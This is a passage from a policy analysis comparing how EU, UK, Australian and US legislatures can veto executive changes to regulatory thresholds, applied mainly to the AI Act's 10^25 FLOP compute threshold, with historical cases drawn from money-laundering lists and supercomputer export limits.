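| What applies after a veto? | Usually the old figure, through revival | The old figure, which never stopped applying |
| Can the executive try again? | After six months, or sooner with consent | At once |

The EU procedure is better for a developer that needs to plan. B's developer would keep its duties until the objection period ended, so they would not disappear and then return. The procedure is worse for opponents of the change, because the required majority is harder to reach and the act takes effect if no vote is held.

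Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold at any time, leaving the rest of the Act unchanged. Revocation takes effect the day after publication unless the decision sets a later date, and existing delegated acts stay in force, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The threat of revocation could deter the Commission from continuing to raise the threshold against Parliament's wishes. But if the complaint were that 10^25 was out of date, revocation would make the problem worse, because only a new law could then change the figure.

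The Commission's power has a first term that ends in the summer of 2029. The term extends automatically by five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before it ends. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before the term ends, so the institutions should receive a report by late 2028, even if the Commission still hasn't used the power.

### Four vetoes on a list of countries

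The best evidence that such vetoes are more than a formality comes from money laundering. Since 2016 the Commission has used delegated acts to list countries whose weak controls threaten the EU's financial system. Banks must make extra checks on business connected with a listed country, so adding a country creates duties for companies, much as adding a use to Annex III would. Parliament or the Council has vetoed changes to this list four times:

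| Date | Who objected | What the Commission wanted | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Parliament | To remove Guyana | The Commission had not made its own assessment, and the list was too narrow |
| May 2017 | Parliament | To remove Guyana and add Ethiopia | The Commission still had no independent method |
| March 2019 | Council | A new list of 23 countries and territories | The process was not transparent and gave countries too little chance to respond |
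| April 2024 | Parliament | To remove the United Arab Emirates, Gibraltar and others | Some of them had not done enough to stop illicit money |

In its resolution of 19 January 2017, Parliament complained that the Commission had relied too heavily on the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering. Members wanted a longer list that included places that helped people evade tax. They objected by 393 votes to 67, with 210 abstentions. This was only 17 votes more than the 376 they needed, as Parliament had more members then.

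Two months later the Commission adopted much the same change and added Ethiopia, and Parliament vetoed that too. The Commission then promised to develop its own method for assessing countries, and Parliament let a later act adding Ethiopia take effect.

In the next dispute, in February 2018, members voted by 357 to 283 to stop an act that added Tunisia, Sri Lanka and Trinidad and Tobago to the list. This was 19 votes short of the required majority of 376, so all three countries were added. Most of the argument had been about Tunisia, but members could only keep it off the list by rejecting the other two as well.

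Parliament liked the new method more than national governments did. In February 2019 the Commission used it to produce a list that included Saudi Arabia and four US territories, among them Puerto Rico. Saudi Arabia and the United States protested, and the Council rejected the list unanimously. The Commission revised its method and in May 2020 adopted a list without Saudi Arabia or the US territories, which took effect.

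The 2024 veto lasted a little over a year. In June 2025 the Commission again moved to take the United Arab Emirates and Gibraltar off the list. An attempt to object failed in Parliament that July, and the change took effect.

These cases show that either institution can defeat the Commission and change what it does next. Most of the objections were about method and evidence, which members could challenge without being experts on any country's banks. They could challenge a compute threshold in the same way if the Commission did not explain why it had chosen 10^26 over 3 × 10^25. But they might struggle to get 361 votes for an objection to a technical figure, which would be less familiar to members than the trade, diplomacy and tax havens involved in the country list.

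The vetoes also kept Guyana on the list until 2020, more than three years after the Commission first tried to remove it. Parliament wanted a longer list and had no particular objection to removing Guyana, but it could reject only the whole act.

### How the threshold ages

EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in 2023. By February 2025, around 20 models appeared to have crossed it, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably cross it in the months after April 2026.

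The main reason is growth in training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found that the computation used to train leading models was doubling about every six months, or growing fourfold a year. At that rate, the time it takes to grow tenfold is

log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.66 years

or about 20 months. If the trend continued, raising the threshold to 10^26 would restore its position relative to the largest models for less than two years. The largest training runs would double in size during the longest possible objection period alone.

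Better methods can bring capable models below the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data, model designs and algorithms can improve a model without more training computation. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model as capable as one that once needed 10^25 FLOP would need 5 × 10^24 after one year and 1.25 × 10^24, one-eighth of the threshold, after three.

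Developers can also improve a model's results after training, for example by letting it work through a problem at length before it answers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* quotes other scholars who observe that many such gains add nothing to training FLOP, so thresholds do not capture them.

The evidence suggests that 10^25 is out of date, but whether it should go up or down depends partly on what the threshold is for. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under that definition, the threshold should rise as the best models improve, or it will cover models that are far behind them. But a model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers is still dangerous when better models exist. If the aim is to catch every model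 above a fixed level of danger, the threshold should probably fall as training methods improve.

Some critics object to relying on a single number. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, described the Act's compute thresholds as a departure from its technologically neutral approach to AI systems. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, includes a proposal to identify the most capable models by their scores on a varied set of tests. Article 51(3) covers benchmarks as well as the FLOP figure, so the Commission could adopt such a method by a delegated act, to which Parliament or the Council could object.

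Tests also have weaknesses, since developers can train models to pass them and regulators can test only models that already exist. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests using compute as an initial filter to find models that need a closer look, which is roughly what a presumption does.

### The dispute over raising the threshold

France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism, presumably one clearer or easier to use than the exception in Article 52. The Commission planned to brief national officials that September and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its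 wider simplification of EU digital law.

Six outside studies on classifying models informed the Commission's work, according to the European Commission (2025). The Joint Research Centre prepared them closely with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. One study, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed regular reviews of the threshold and a framework for adjusting it, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a more specific recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

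In February 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Work on the criteria for systemic risk was among the lower priorities. A review need not lead to an amendment, and Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had not committed to making one.

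The Act's text still set the threshold at 10^25 on 27 July 2026. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). National officials on the EU's AI Board met on 18 November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions a briefing on technological developments at that meeting but no change to the threshold. Even if the Commission had adopted a delegated act that day, the three-month objection period would have run into February 2027.

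The Commission may have had sensible reasons to wait. Developers had prepared for enforcement under the 10^25 threshold, and a new figure in the same month would have confused them. Raising the threshold would also have looked odd in the autumn, when the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Uuk reports that researchers and members of the European Parliament were by then urging EU leaders to enforce the existing rules fully. They also wanted the EU to be able to check how much computation developers report using, since a precise threshold is of little use if those figures are wrong.

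Their veto gave Parliament and the Council little power over the delay, because they had no delegated act to reject. A government or EU institution can sue the Commission for failing to act. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by not adopting delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals. But the law in that case had set a deadline of 13 December 2013. Under Article 51(3), a court would first have to decide that a change had become "necessary", and judges would probably leave much of that decision to the Commission.

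### Designating one model at a time

The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic-risk model without changing the threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists. The developer can challenge the designation in the EU's courts, but Parliament and the Council have no vote on it.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a model that generates proteins. ESM3's training took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, so the paper relies on other criteria in the Act, including the kind of data a model takes in and produces. Using these criteria may be the best way to deal with a small model trained on dangerous biological data, because lowering the general threshold to 10^24 would also cover many ordinary chatbots.

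Designation is also much faster than a delegated act and can respond to evidence about a particular model, but it gives the Commission more discretion. If the Commission designated one model but not a similar rival, the designated model's developer could go to court, while members of Parliament could only ask for an explanation. Parliament could, however, veto a delegated act that rewrote the criteria for designation.

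The Commission has set another important figure that was not subject to any veto. Its July 2025 guidelines use 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate text, images or video to indicate which models are general-purpose. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that level and another 126 that might have reached it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but a developer whose model is just above 10^23 FLOP will probably treat them much as social media companies treat the Australian regulator's guidelines on age checks.

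### Moving the high-risk dates by legislation

The rules for high-risk uses in Annex III were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines of April and August 2025. They published the first relevant standard only in October 2026. The Commission had no delegated power to change when the rules would apply, so it had to propose a new law.

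The result was Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The Annex III rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

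Parliament and the Council used their power under this procedure to amend the text. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed that the rules start once it decided that standards and other support were ready, with fixed dates only as a backstop. The final law uses only fixed dates. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Denmark supported these "definitive deadlines". The law also bans AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent.

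Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismissed the changes as "more cosmetic than real" and argued that they only bought time. Still, the institutions passed a full law in about eight months, only two months longer than the maximum objection period for a delegated act. They had a publicly known deadline, which the compute threshold lacks. They could also have tried to change the 10^25 threshold while the Act was open for amendment, but none of the regulation's 43 numbered changes to the AI Act alters it.

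### New delegated powers in the 2026 regulation

The same regulation gives the Commission three more powers to make delegated acts:

| Subject | What the Commission can do | Time to object |
|---|---|---|
| Products already under EU safety laws | Limit AI Act duties where the other law protects people at least as well | Three months, plus three |
| Bodies that assess high-risk systems | Change the categories of AI for which they can qualify | Three months, plus three |
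| Machinery | Add safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules | Two months, plus two |

The power over regulated products could matter most to companies, because it determines which of them escape duties. The Commission must use it by 2 August 2027. If it misses that date, Parliament or a member state could bring the kind of case that Sweden won. Such a case would be much harder over the compute threshold.

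A veto would have opposite effects on the product and machinery rules. If Parliament rejected an act that relaxed duties for medical devices, the full duties would apply from their start date. But the 2026 regulation removed machinery from the products to which those duties apply directly, and left the Commission to write equivalent requirements. If Parliament rejected those requirements as too weak, a factory robot's AI would have to meet only the existing machinery rules until the Commission issued new requirements.

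## United States: computer export thresholds and waiting periods in Congress

The US executive changed a computer export threshold six times between 1999 and 2006. Congress had no vote on any of the changes. The law only required the President to report the reasons for a new level and then wait before putting it into effect.

### The limit on computer exports

In the 1990s, American officials worried that other governments would use fast US-made computers to design nuclear weapons. Export rules issued in January 1996 divided countries into four tiers and set different limits for each. Tier 3 covered countries that might pose a security risk, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel.

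The limits were in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This measures speed, not total training computation. Officials worked out the rating from a machine's design. A calculation on 64-bit numbers counted in full and one on 32-bit numbers as two-thirds. If several processors shared a memory, the first counted in full and the others at 75 per cent, so a machine with eight processors of 1,000 MTOPS each scored

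1,000 + (7 × 750) = 6,250 MTOPS.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) pointed out that the rating indicated a machine's raw speed, not how well it would perform a particular task. GAO (the General Accounting Office, renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004) audits the executive for Congress.

Until 1998, civilian buyers in tier 3 could receive computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. The defence authorisation act for 1998 added a lower limit of 2,000 MTOPS, above which an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department in advance. The heads of five agencies then had ten days to object. If any of them objected in writing, the exporter needed a licence; otherwise, the sale could go ahead. In the first reporting year, 390 computers above the limit went to tier 3 countries, according to the *Commerce Report* (1999) by BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau.

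The President could set a new level, but it could not take effect until 180 days after a report reached four congressional committees. In October 2000 Congress shortened the wait to 60 days for later reports. The text of the law in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* requires each report to cover:

- how far other countries could already supply computers between the old level and the new one
- all potential uses of military significance for computers at the new level
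- the effect of those uses on US national security

The report had to be unclassified, though it could have a secret supplement.

Congress restricted changes to the list of countries more tightly than changes to the computer export threshold. Removing a country required a 120-day waiting period, and the President could not remove nuclear-weapon states outside NATO, including China and Russia.

### Five increases and a new unit

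| Announced | Old level | New level | In effect for advance notice | Minimum wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 2,000 MTOPS | 6,500 MTOPS | January 2000 | 180 days |
| February 2000 | 6,500 MTOPS | 12,500 MTOPS | August 2000 | 180 days |
| August 2000 | 12,500 MTOPS | 28,000 MTOPS | February 2001 | 180 days |
| January 2001 | 28,000 MTOPS | 85,000 MTOPS | March 2001 | 60 days |
| January 2002 | 85,000 MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS | March 2002 | 60 days |
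| Early 2006 | 190,000 MTOPS | 0.75 Weighted TeraFLOPS | April 2006 | 60 days |

The last change adopted the unit that Australia's export list also uses.

The waiting period applied only to the threshold for advance notice. The executive could raise the separate licence threshold immediately, which is why official accounts of the August 2000 change differ. GAO described the new licence threshold of 28,000 MTOPS as "effective immediately", while the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) said that the changes did not take full effect until the next fiscal year because of the waiting period. In the meantime, an exporter selling a 20,000 MTOPS computer to India no longer automatically needed a licence, but still had to give notice and allow ten days for objections.

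The threshold rose 95-fold in the 30 months between the first announcement and the fifth. If computer speeds doubled every 18 months, a common rule of thumb at the time, they would have roughly tripled over that period. Most of the increase must therefore have come from correcting a threshold that was already too low, or from a decision to loosen controls.

### What the auditors found

GAO examined most of the President's reports and repeatedly found that they included too little about what a foreign military could do with fast computers, although they explained that such computers were becoming easy to buy.

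The July 1999 report did not fully meet the law's requirements, according to GAO (1999). It justified the increase partly by calling such computers "widely available" and their export "uncontrollable". Neither law nor regulation defined either term, so an administration could call a computer's export uncontrollable without meeting any test.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the January 2001 increase to 85,000 MTOPS was also inadequately justified. In his report, the President recognised that countries could link ordinary computers into a cluster for more power, but he did not address all the military uses or assess their effect on security. The January 2002 report again concentrated on availability, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report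 on the change of unit still did not cover everything the 1998 law required.

The executive explained its decision badly, but it may still have been right to raise the limit. GAO reported in December 2000 that clustering had made the controls ineffective, and it called MTOPS an "outdated and invalid" measure, according to a later GAO document. If a foreign laboratory could link 20 permitted machines, refusing to sell it one larger machine achieved little.

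### Was the wait worth having?

Computer companies complained that ordinary machines exceeded the existing limit before a new one took effect. In August 1999 Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, and advertised it as a supercomputer. The President had announced a higher limit the month before, but the old one applied until January 2000. The later limit of 28,000 MTOPS had not yet taken effect when the President announced an increase to 85,000, and it then applied for only about a month.

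The waiting period probably did less damage than the gaps between updates. If computer speeds double every 18 months, they grow by about 26 per cent in 180 days and 8 per cent in 60 days. The President could have allowed for that growth by setting each limit somewhat higher. But the limit of 2,000 MTOPS, which the law introduced in November 1997, remained in force for more than two years.

A waiting period leaves a threshold further out of date when the technology grows faster. According to the 2024 estimate, the computation used to train leading AI models was growing fourfold a year, or about 26 per cent every 60 days. A 60-day wait for an AI threshold would therefore let training runs grow by as much as computer performance did during the old 180-day wait.

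In return, Congress got an unclassified explanation for each increase, which it could check against a list of topics set by law. Because the law required the report to cover military uses, an auditor could show that the executive had left them out. The Australian minister who raised the limit for exported computers in 2024 had no such list to follow.

The longer wait also gave GAO time to publish its reviews of the July 1999 and August 2000 changes before the new notice levels took effect. After Congress cut the wait to 60 days, GAO's reviews of the 2002 and 2006 changes came out months after those changes took effect.

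Nevertheless, every increase went ahead. The President could send an incomplete report, wait the required number of days and change the level, unless Congress passed a law to stop the change. GAO repeatedly criticized the reports, but later ones did not satisfy it either. In 2017 President Trump delegated the job of preparing the reports to the Secretary of Commerce.

### Why one house cannot veto a rule

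The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v Chadha* (1983) prevented Congress from letting either house reject an increase in the threshold on its own. Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation in 1974. The immigration law of the time allowed either house of Congress to overrule such a suspension, and the House of Representatives did so in December 1975.

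The Court held by seven votes to two that this one-house veto was unconstitutional. The House's vote had changed a person's legal rights, which made it a legislative act. The Constitution requires both houses to pass a legislative act and then present it to the President, who can sign or veto it. Two weeks later the Court upheld decisions against vetoes of agency rules, including a veto that required a vote in both houses but bypassed the President.

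Justice White, dissenting, objected that Congress had put similar vetoes in nearly 200 laws. He argued that if Congress could let an agency make rules without a vote in either house, it could also keep a veto over those rules. Without the veto, he said, Congress had to choose between writing every detail itself and giving up control. His argument resembles the reasoning behind Australian disallowance. The majority, however, thought convenience could not override the constitutional procedure.

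Chadha won, and the Attorney General kept the power to suspend deportations, because the Court removed only the veto from the law. If Congress passed an AI law modelled on Australia's, a court could likewise strike out the Senate's power to disallow a compute threshold and leave the regulator's power to change it. That would be the worst result for legislators who agreed to delegate the power only because they could disallow its use. They could guard against this by stating in the law that if either power is struck out, the other ends too.

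### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gave Congress back some of the power it had lost. Agencies must send new rules to both houses and to GAO. A major rule, usually one with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million, normally cannot take effect for 60 days. Congress can cancel a rule by joint resolution, which needs a majority in both houses and the President's signature. If the resolution is introduced in time, a special Senate procedure prevents opponents from filibustering it.

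The President's veto is the main obstacle to congressional disapproval. Presidents will rarely sign a resolution against their own administration's rules, and Congress needs two-thirds of those voting in each house to override a veto. If a US agency raised a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP against the wishes of Congress, opponents would probably need 67 of the 100 senators and 290 of the 435 representatives to block it. The Australian Senate could disallow an equivalent change with 39 of its 76 votes.

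Most successful resolutions have therefore come soon after a change of president, when the new president was happy to cancel a predecessor's rules. Congress overturned one rule under the Act in 2001, 16 across 2017 and 2018, and three in 2021. Incoming Australian governments have used disallowance in much the same way.

Cancelling a rule has more severe consequences in the United States than in Australia. The law treats the rule as if it had never taken effect, and the agency cannot make another that is "substantially the same" until Congress passes a law allowing it. In Australia, the bar on remaking a rule lasts six months. The American Act does not define "substantially the same", so an agency that proposed a threshold of 1.1 × 10^26 after Congress cancelled one of 10^26 could face the same argument the Australian government faced over its court fees, but under a bar with no end date.

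### What Congress could copy

The British affirmative procedure would be easier to copy than Australian disallowance. Congress could provide that a new threshold has no effect until both houses approve it by joint resolution. The President would presumably sign, since the change came from the executive, and either house could block the change by refusing to vote on it. This would give each house something close to the veto it lost in *Chadha*. The House of Representatives has several times passed the REINS Act, which would require such approval for all major rules. Under this procedure, however, a busy or divided Congress could leave an outdated threshold in force for years.

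Congress can also keep its 1998 approach of only requiring the executive to report and wait, since the Court in *Chadha* distinguished such laws from the legislative veto it struck down. State legislatures' powers over agency rules depend on their own constitutions, so none of this settles what those with AI laws can do.

### Reviewing exports of AI chips

In December 2025, as the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. The bill would require the executive to notify Congress before licensing exports of advanced chips to China and certain other countries, and Congress would have 30 days to block the export by joint resolution, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits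 Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) compared this process to congressional oversight of arms sales.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, said the bill would apply the process used for arms sales since 1976. That process was originally stronger because the two houses could block a sale without the President. After *Chadha*, Congress changed it to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto. In 2019 both houses passed three of these resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

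The House and Senate versions of the chip proposal gave Congress different powers. Mast's June 2026 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), kept the joint resolution for blocking a licence. It doubled the notice period to 60 days for licences sent to Congress between 10 July and 7 September, when members are often away. But Congress still had to enact the resolution within 30 days, so the extra month might have been of little use. The corresponding clause of the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Senator Jim Banks introduced in April with bipartisan support, imposed a 30-day wait and did not mention a joint resolution.

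Both versions also let the Commerce Department change the technical limits that decide which chips need a licence. One limit was a "total processing performance" of 4,800. This measure is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it uses, so a chip performing 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second would score 4,800. Officials could not begin changing the limits until two years after they sent Congress a strategy on AI competition. After that, they would need approval from a committee of executive agencies, a finding that the change would not harm national security, and 30 days' consultation with two congressional committees.

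Mast's version would therefore have given Congress a special procedure for blocking a single sale but none for blocking a change to the limits, even though the change could matter more. If officials rewrote the limits to exclude a chip, the new law would not require a licence for it, and Congress would have no sale to review. The 1998 law had at least specified what the executive must explain before raising the limit for everyone.

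In July 2026 Banks got his proposal into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The final House text, published on 8 December, included the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other export control bills. It would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell models to China for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) wrote in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill had "measures to give Congress power over advanced chip exports", which could mean either a congressional veto or a waiting period.

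The House could vote on the bill that week, and the Senate and the President would still have to approve it. Including the proposal in the defence bill makes it harder for the President to block, because he would have to veto the whole bill. The tactic may still fail. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure from that year's defence bill. A later resolution against a single chip licence would be separate from the defence bill, so the President could more easily veto it.

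## A compute threshold and a high-risk list under each procedure

The real cases so far are hard to compare because they differ in subject as well as procedure. One vote concerned court fees, for example, and another tax havens. Putting the same two changes through every procedure makes comparison easier. In the first, a minister or regulator raises a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, so the developers of models B and C no longer have to arrange outside testing. In the second, the threshold falls from 10^26 to 10^25, and the testing requirement applies to B and C again. Model D needs testing under either threshold, and model A under neither.

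The period for legislative review starts when the executive registers the instrument, lays it, or sends it to the legislature. The work before that can take much longer than the review, as it did for Britain's online safety thresholds.

### Thirty-six sitting days on a real calendar

Disallowance in Australia ordinarily takes at most 36 sitting days. The Senate sat on 66 days in 2023, 52 in 2024 and 36 in 2025, an election year, according to the sitting dates in the Parliament of Australia's *Senate Hansard*. Its calendar for 2026 scheduled 57 sitting days.

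Suppose that the minister registers the increase to 10^26 on Friday 5 September 2025, the day after the Senate rose for more than seven weeks:

| Last possible day for | Date | Days after registration |
|---|---|---|
| Tabling in the Senate | 4 November 2025 | 60 |
| Notice of a disallowance motion | 5 March 2026 | 181 |
| A vote, or automatic disallowance | 23 June 2026 | 291 |

The 36 sitting days therefore take about nine and a half months. If the minister had waited until 27 February 2026, just before a busy month, the period would have ended on 10 September, after 195 days (about six and a half months). If it had started on 14 February 2025, with an election ahead, it would have lasted 382 days.

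The House of Representatives has its own disallowance period, which will usually end before the Senate's. The Point's *Parliament sits for less than half the year* (2025) counted four weeks on the proposed 2026 calendar when the House would sit while the Senate held hearings on government spending, and only one when the Senate would sit alone.

Few instruments take the longest possible time. But even if the Senate had received the increase on its first day back, 27 October, and nobody had objected, senators could have given notice until 4 February 2026, 152 days after registration. Because only sitting days count, the time left for notice can also stay the same for weeks. The Parliament of Australia's list for 12 May 2026 shows that instruments tabled on 1 April still had all 15 sitting days left.

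Resolving a disallowance motion can take months, even when the rules concern safety. On 5 November 2025 Senator Shoebridge gave notice of a motion to disallow regulations on naval nuclear power. The Senate had postponed the motion four times by 27 November, according to the Parliament of Australia, and under the ordinary limit it could have stayed unresolved until 10 March 2026.

### The increase under six procedures

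| Procedure | Days until 10^26 applies | Days until it is safe from a veto | Who can block it | Can they change the number? | Number after a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian disallowance | 1 | Up to 195 or 291 on the dates above, and 382 around an election | Either house | No | 10^25, if the minister amended the old instrument |
| UK made negative | 21, by convention | 40, or about 82 with a six-week recess | Either House | No | Unclear until ministers make another instrument |
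| UK draft affirmative | About 50 to 75 | The same | Either House | No | 10^25, which never stopped applying |
| UK made affirmative | 0 | Up to 28 or 40, plus long recesses | Either House, even by not voting | No | Depends on the parent Act |
| EU objection | About 92, or 184 if extended | The same | 361 members of Parliament, or a qualified majority in the Council | No | 10^25, which never stopped applying |
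| US-style waiting period | 60 | No veto to wait for | Congress, by passing a law | Yes, in that law | Whatever the law provides |

The draft affirmative procedure has no general deadline, so its figures are examples taken from the two British instruments whose dates are given earlier. Reducing the threshold to 10^25 would take as many days under each procedure as the change shown in the table, and a successful veto would leave the threshold at 10^26 wherever the table has 10^25.

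Under Australian disallowance, the new compute threshold takes effect almost at once but stays open to a veto for longer than under the other procedures. With the draft affirmative procedure and the EU objection period, the change takes effect only after the legislature has had its chance to stop it. Under the made affirmative procedure, the change is in force for a few weeks before the legislature decides on it, and the minister has to win two votes to keep it in force.

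The effect of a vote to annul is least certain under the UK's made negative procedure. Under section 5 of the Statutory Instruments Act 1946, once either House votes to annul an instrument, "no further proceedings shall be taken thereunder". This prevents anyone from acting under the instrument, but it does not restore the 10^25 threshold in regulations that the minister has already amended. A company might reasonably be unsure which threshold to follow.

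If an American agency set a new threshold by rule, Congress could use the Congressional Review Act's fast procedure to overturn it for roughly 60 working days of each chamber, which is much longer than 60 calendar days. The count starts again the next year for rules that arrive late in a session. The Congressional Research Service (2026) estimated that this applied to rules submitted from 19 August 2025. A threshold sent to Congress on 5 September 2025 would therefore have faced a new review period in 2026, although it could have taken effect in early November 2025.

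### How far training compute grows meanwhile

If the compute used to train frontier models grows by a factor of g each year, then over a number of days it grows by

g^(days ÷ 365).

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts g at 5 since 2020, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 6. This is somewhat faster than the fourfold growth that researchers estimated in 2024.

| Period | Days | Growth if g = 5 | Growth if g = 4 to 6 |
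|---|---|---|---|
| UK negative procedure, no long recess | 40 | 1.2 times | 1.2 to 1.2 |
| US-style wait | 60 | 1.3 times | 1.3 to 1.3 |
| UK draft affirmative, as for the online safety thresholds | 73 | 1.4 times | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| EU objection period, extended | 184 | 2.3 times | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| Australia, from 27 February 2026 | 195 | 2.4 times | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| Australia, from 5 September 2025 | 291 | 3.6 times | 3.0 to 4.2 |
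| Australia, from 14 February 2025 | 382 | 5.4 times | 4.3 to 6.5 |

In the EU, this growth makes the new threshold less generous by the time it takes effect. After 184 days, a threshold of 10^26 is as high relative to the largest training runs as 4.4 × 10^25 was on the day the Commission sent the update to Parliament and the Council.

In Australia, the 10^26 threshold applies from the start, so growth in frontier compute matters only if the old threshold returns. If the Senate disallowed the increase on 23 June 2026, the threshold would go back to 10^25. Relative to the frontier, that would be as strict as 2.8 × 10^24 would have been the previous September. Keeping the old threshold's relative position would require 3.6 × 10^25, which the Senate cannot choose. Senators who thought they were voting for the status quo would be choosing a stricter rule than either side had defended when the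 minister acted.

At g = 5, training compute grows tenfold in about 17 months, so a parliament that keeps refusing to raise the threshold slowly makes the rule stricter for companies near the frontier. Refusing to lower it affects those companies less, since their models will pass the higher threshold anyway. That refusal matters more for a developer that builds dangerous abilities into a small, efficient model, whose training compute may never reach 10^26.

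These figures are only a rough guide, because the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP mostly affects companies some way behind the leaders, and those companies' training runs may not grow at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so it would need testing under either threshold.

Growth in training compute could also slow. Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of this growth, but runs of more than about nine months seem to make little economic sense, and frontier developers could reach that limit around 2027 (Epoch AI). The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate, training compute would roughly double over 291 days instead of growing 3.6 times.

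### A veto on the last possible day

Suppose that the Senate waits until 23 June 2026 to act. By then, developers have spent nine months under a threshold that is about to disappear. What happens to them depends on whether the minister had raised the threshold or lowered it:

| | The Senate vetoes the increase, so 10^25 returns | The Senate vetoes the reduction, so 10^26 returns |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that tested its model | Paid for tests the law did not require at the time | Paid for tests the law required, and cannot recover the cost |
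| A developer that did not test | Acted lawfully, but may have to start testing now | Broke the law and can still be liable for it |
| A model released untested in between | Remains a lawful release | Remains an unlawful release, though new models of that size need no test |

The table assumes a duty to test before release. In both columns, the earlier law revives only "from that time onwards", in the words of the Federal Register of Legislation.

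British law treats liability in much the same way. Sections 15 and 16 of the Interpretation Act 1978 preserve obligations and penalties that arose before a repeal, unless the law shows a contrary intention. Under the made negative procedure, if ministers had followed the 21-day convention and there had been no recess, a veto on day 40 would come after developers had spent 19 days under the changed rule. Under the made affirmative procedure, they would have spent up to 40 days under a rule that then lapsed.

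This should affect how a developer responds to a reduction. Suppose testing costs c, the fine is F and the chance that the regulator enforces the rule is q. A developer that thinks only about money will test if

c < q × F.

The formula omits the chance of a later veto because a veto would not erase the breach. If testing costs $2 million, the fine is $40 million and there is a one-in-ten chance of enforcement, the expected fine is $4 million, so the developer should test. A developer with patient investors might instead hold the model back until June, but a nine-month wait could leave it with an outdated product.

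The American calculation is different, because cancellation under the Congressional Review Act is retroactive and would probably cancel the fine too. If p is the chance of cancellation, the developer will test only if

c < (1 − p) × q × F.

With a 60 per cent chance of cancellation, the expected fine falls to $1.6 million, and the developer might risk breaking the rule. A retroactive veto is fairer to companies that broke a rule Congress later rejects, but it gives companies a reason to ignore new rules around a change of president.

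### Why raising and lowering the threshold are different

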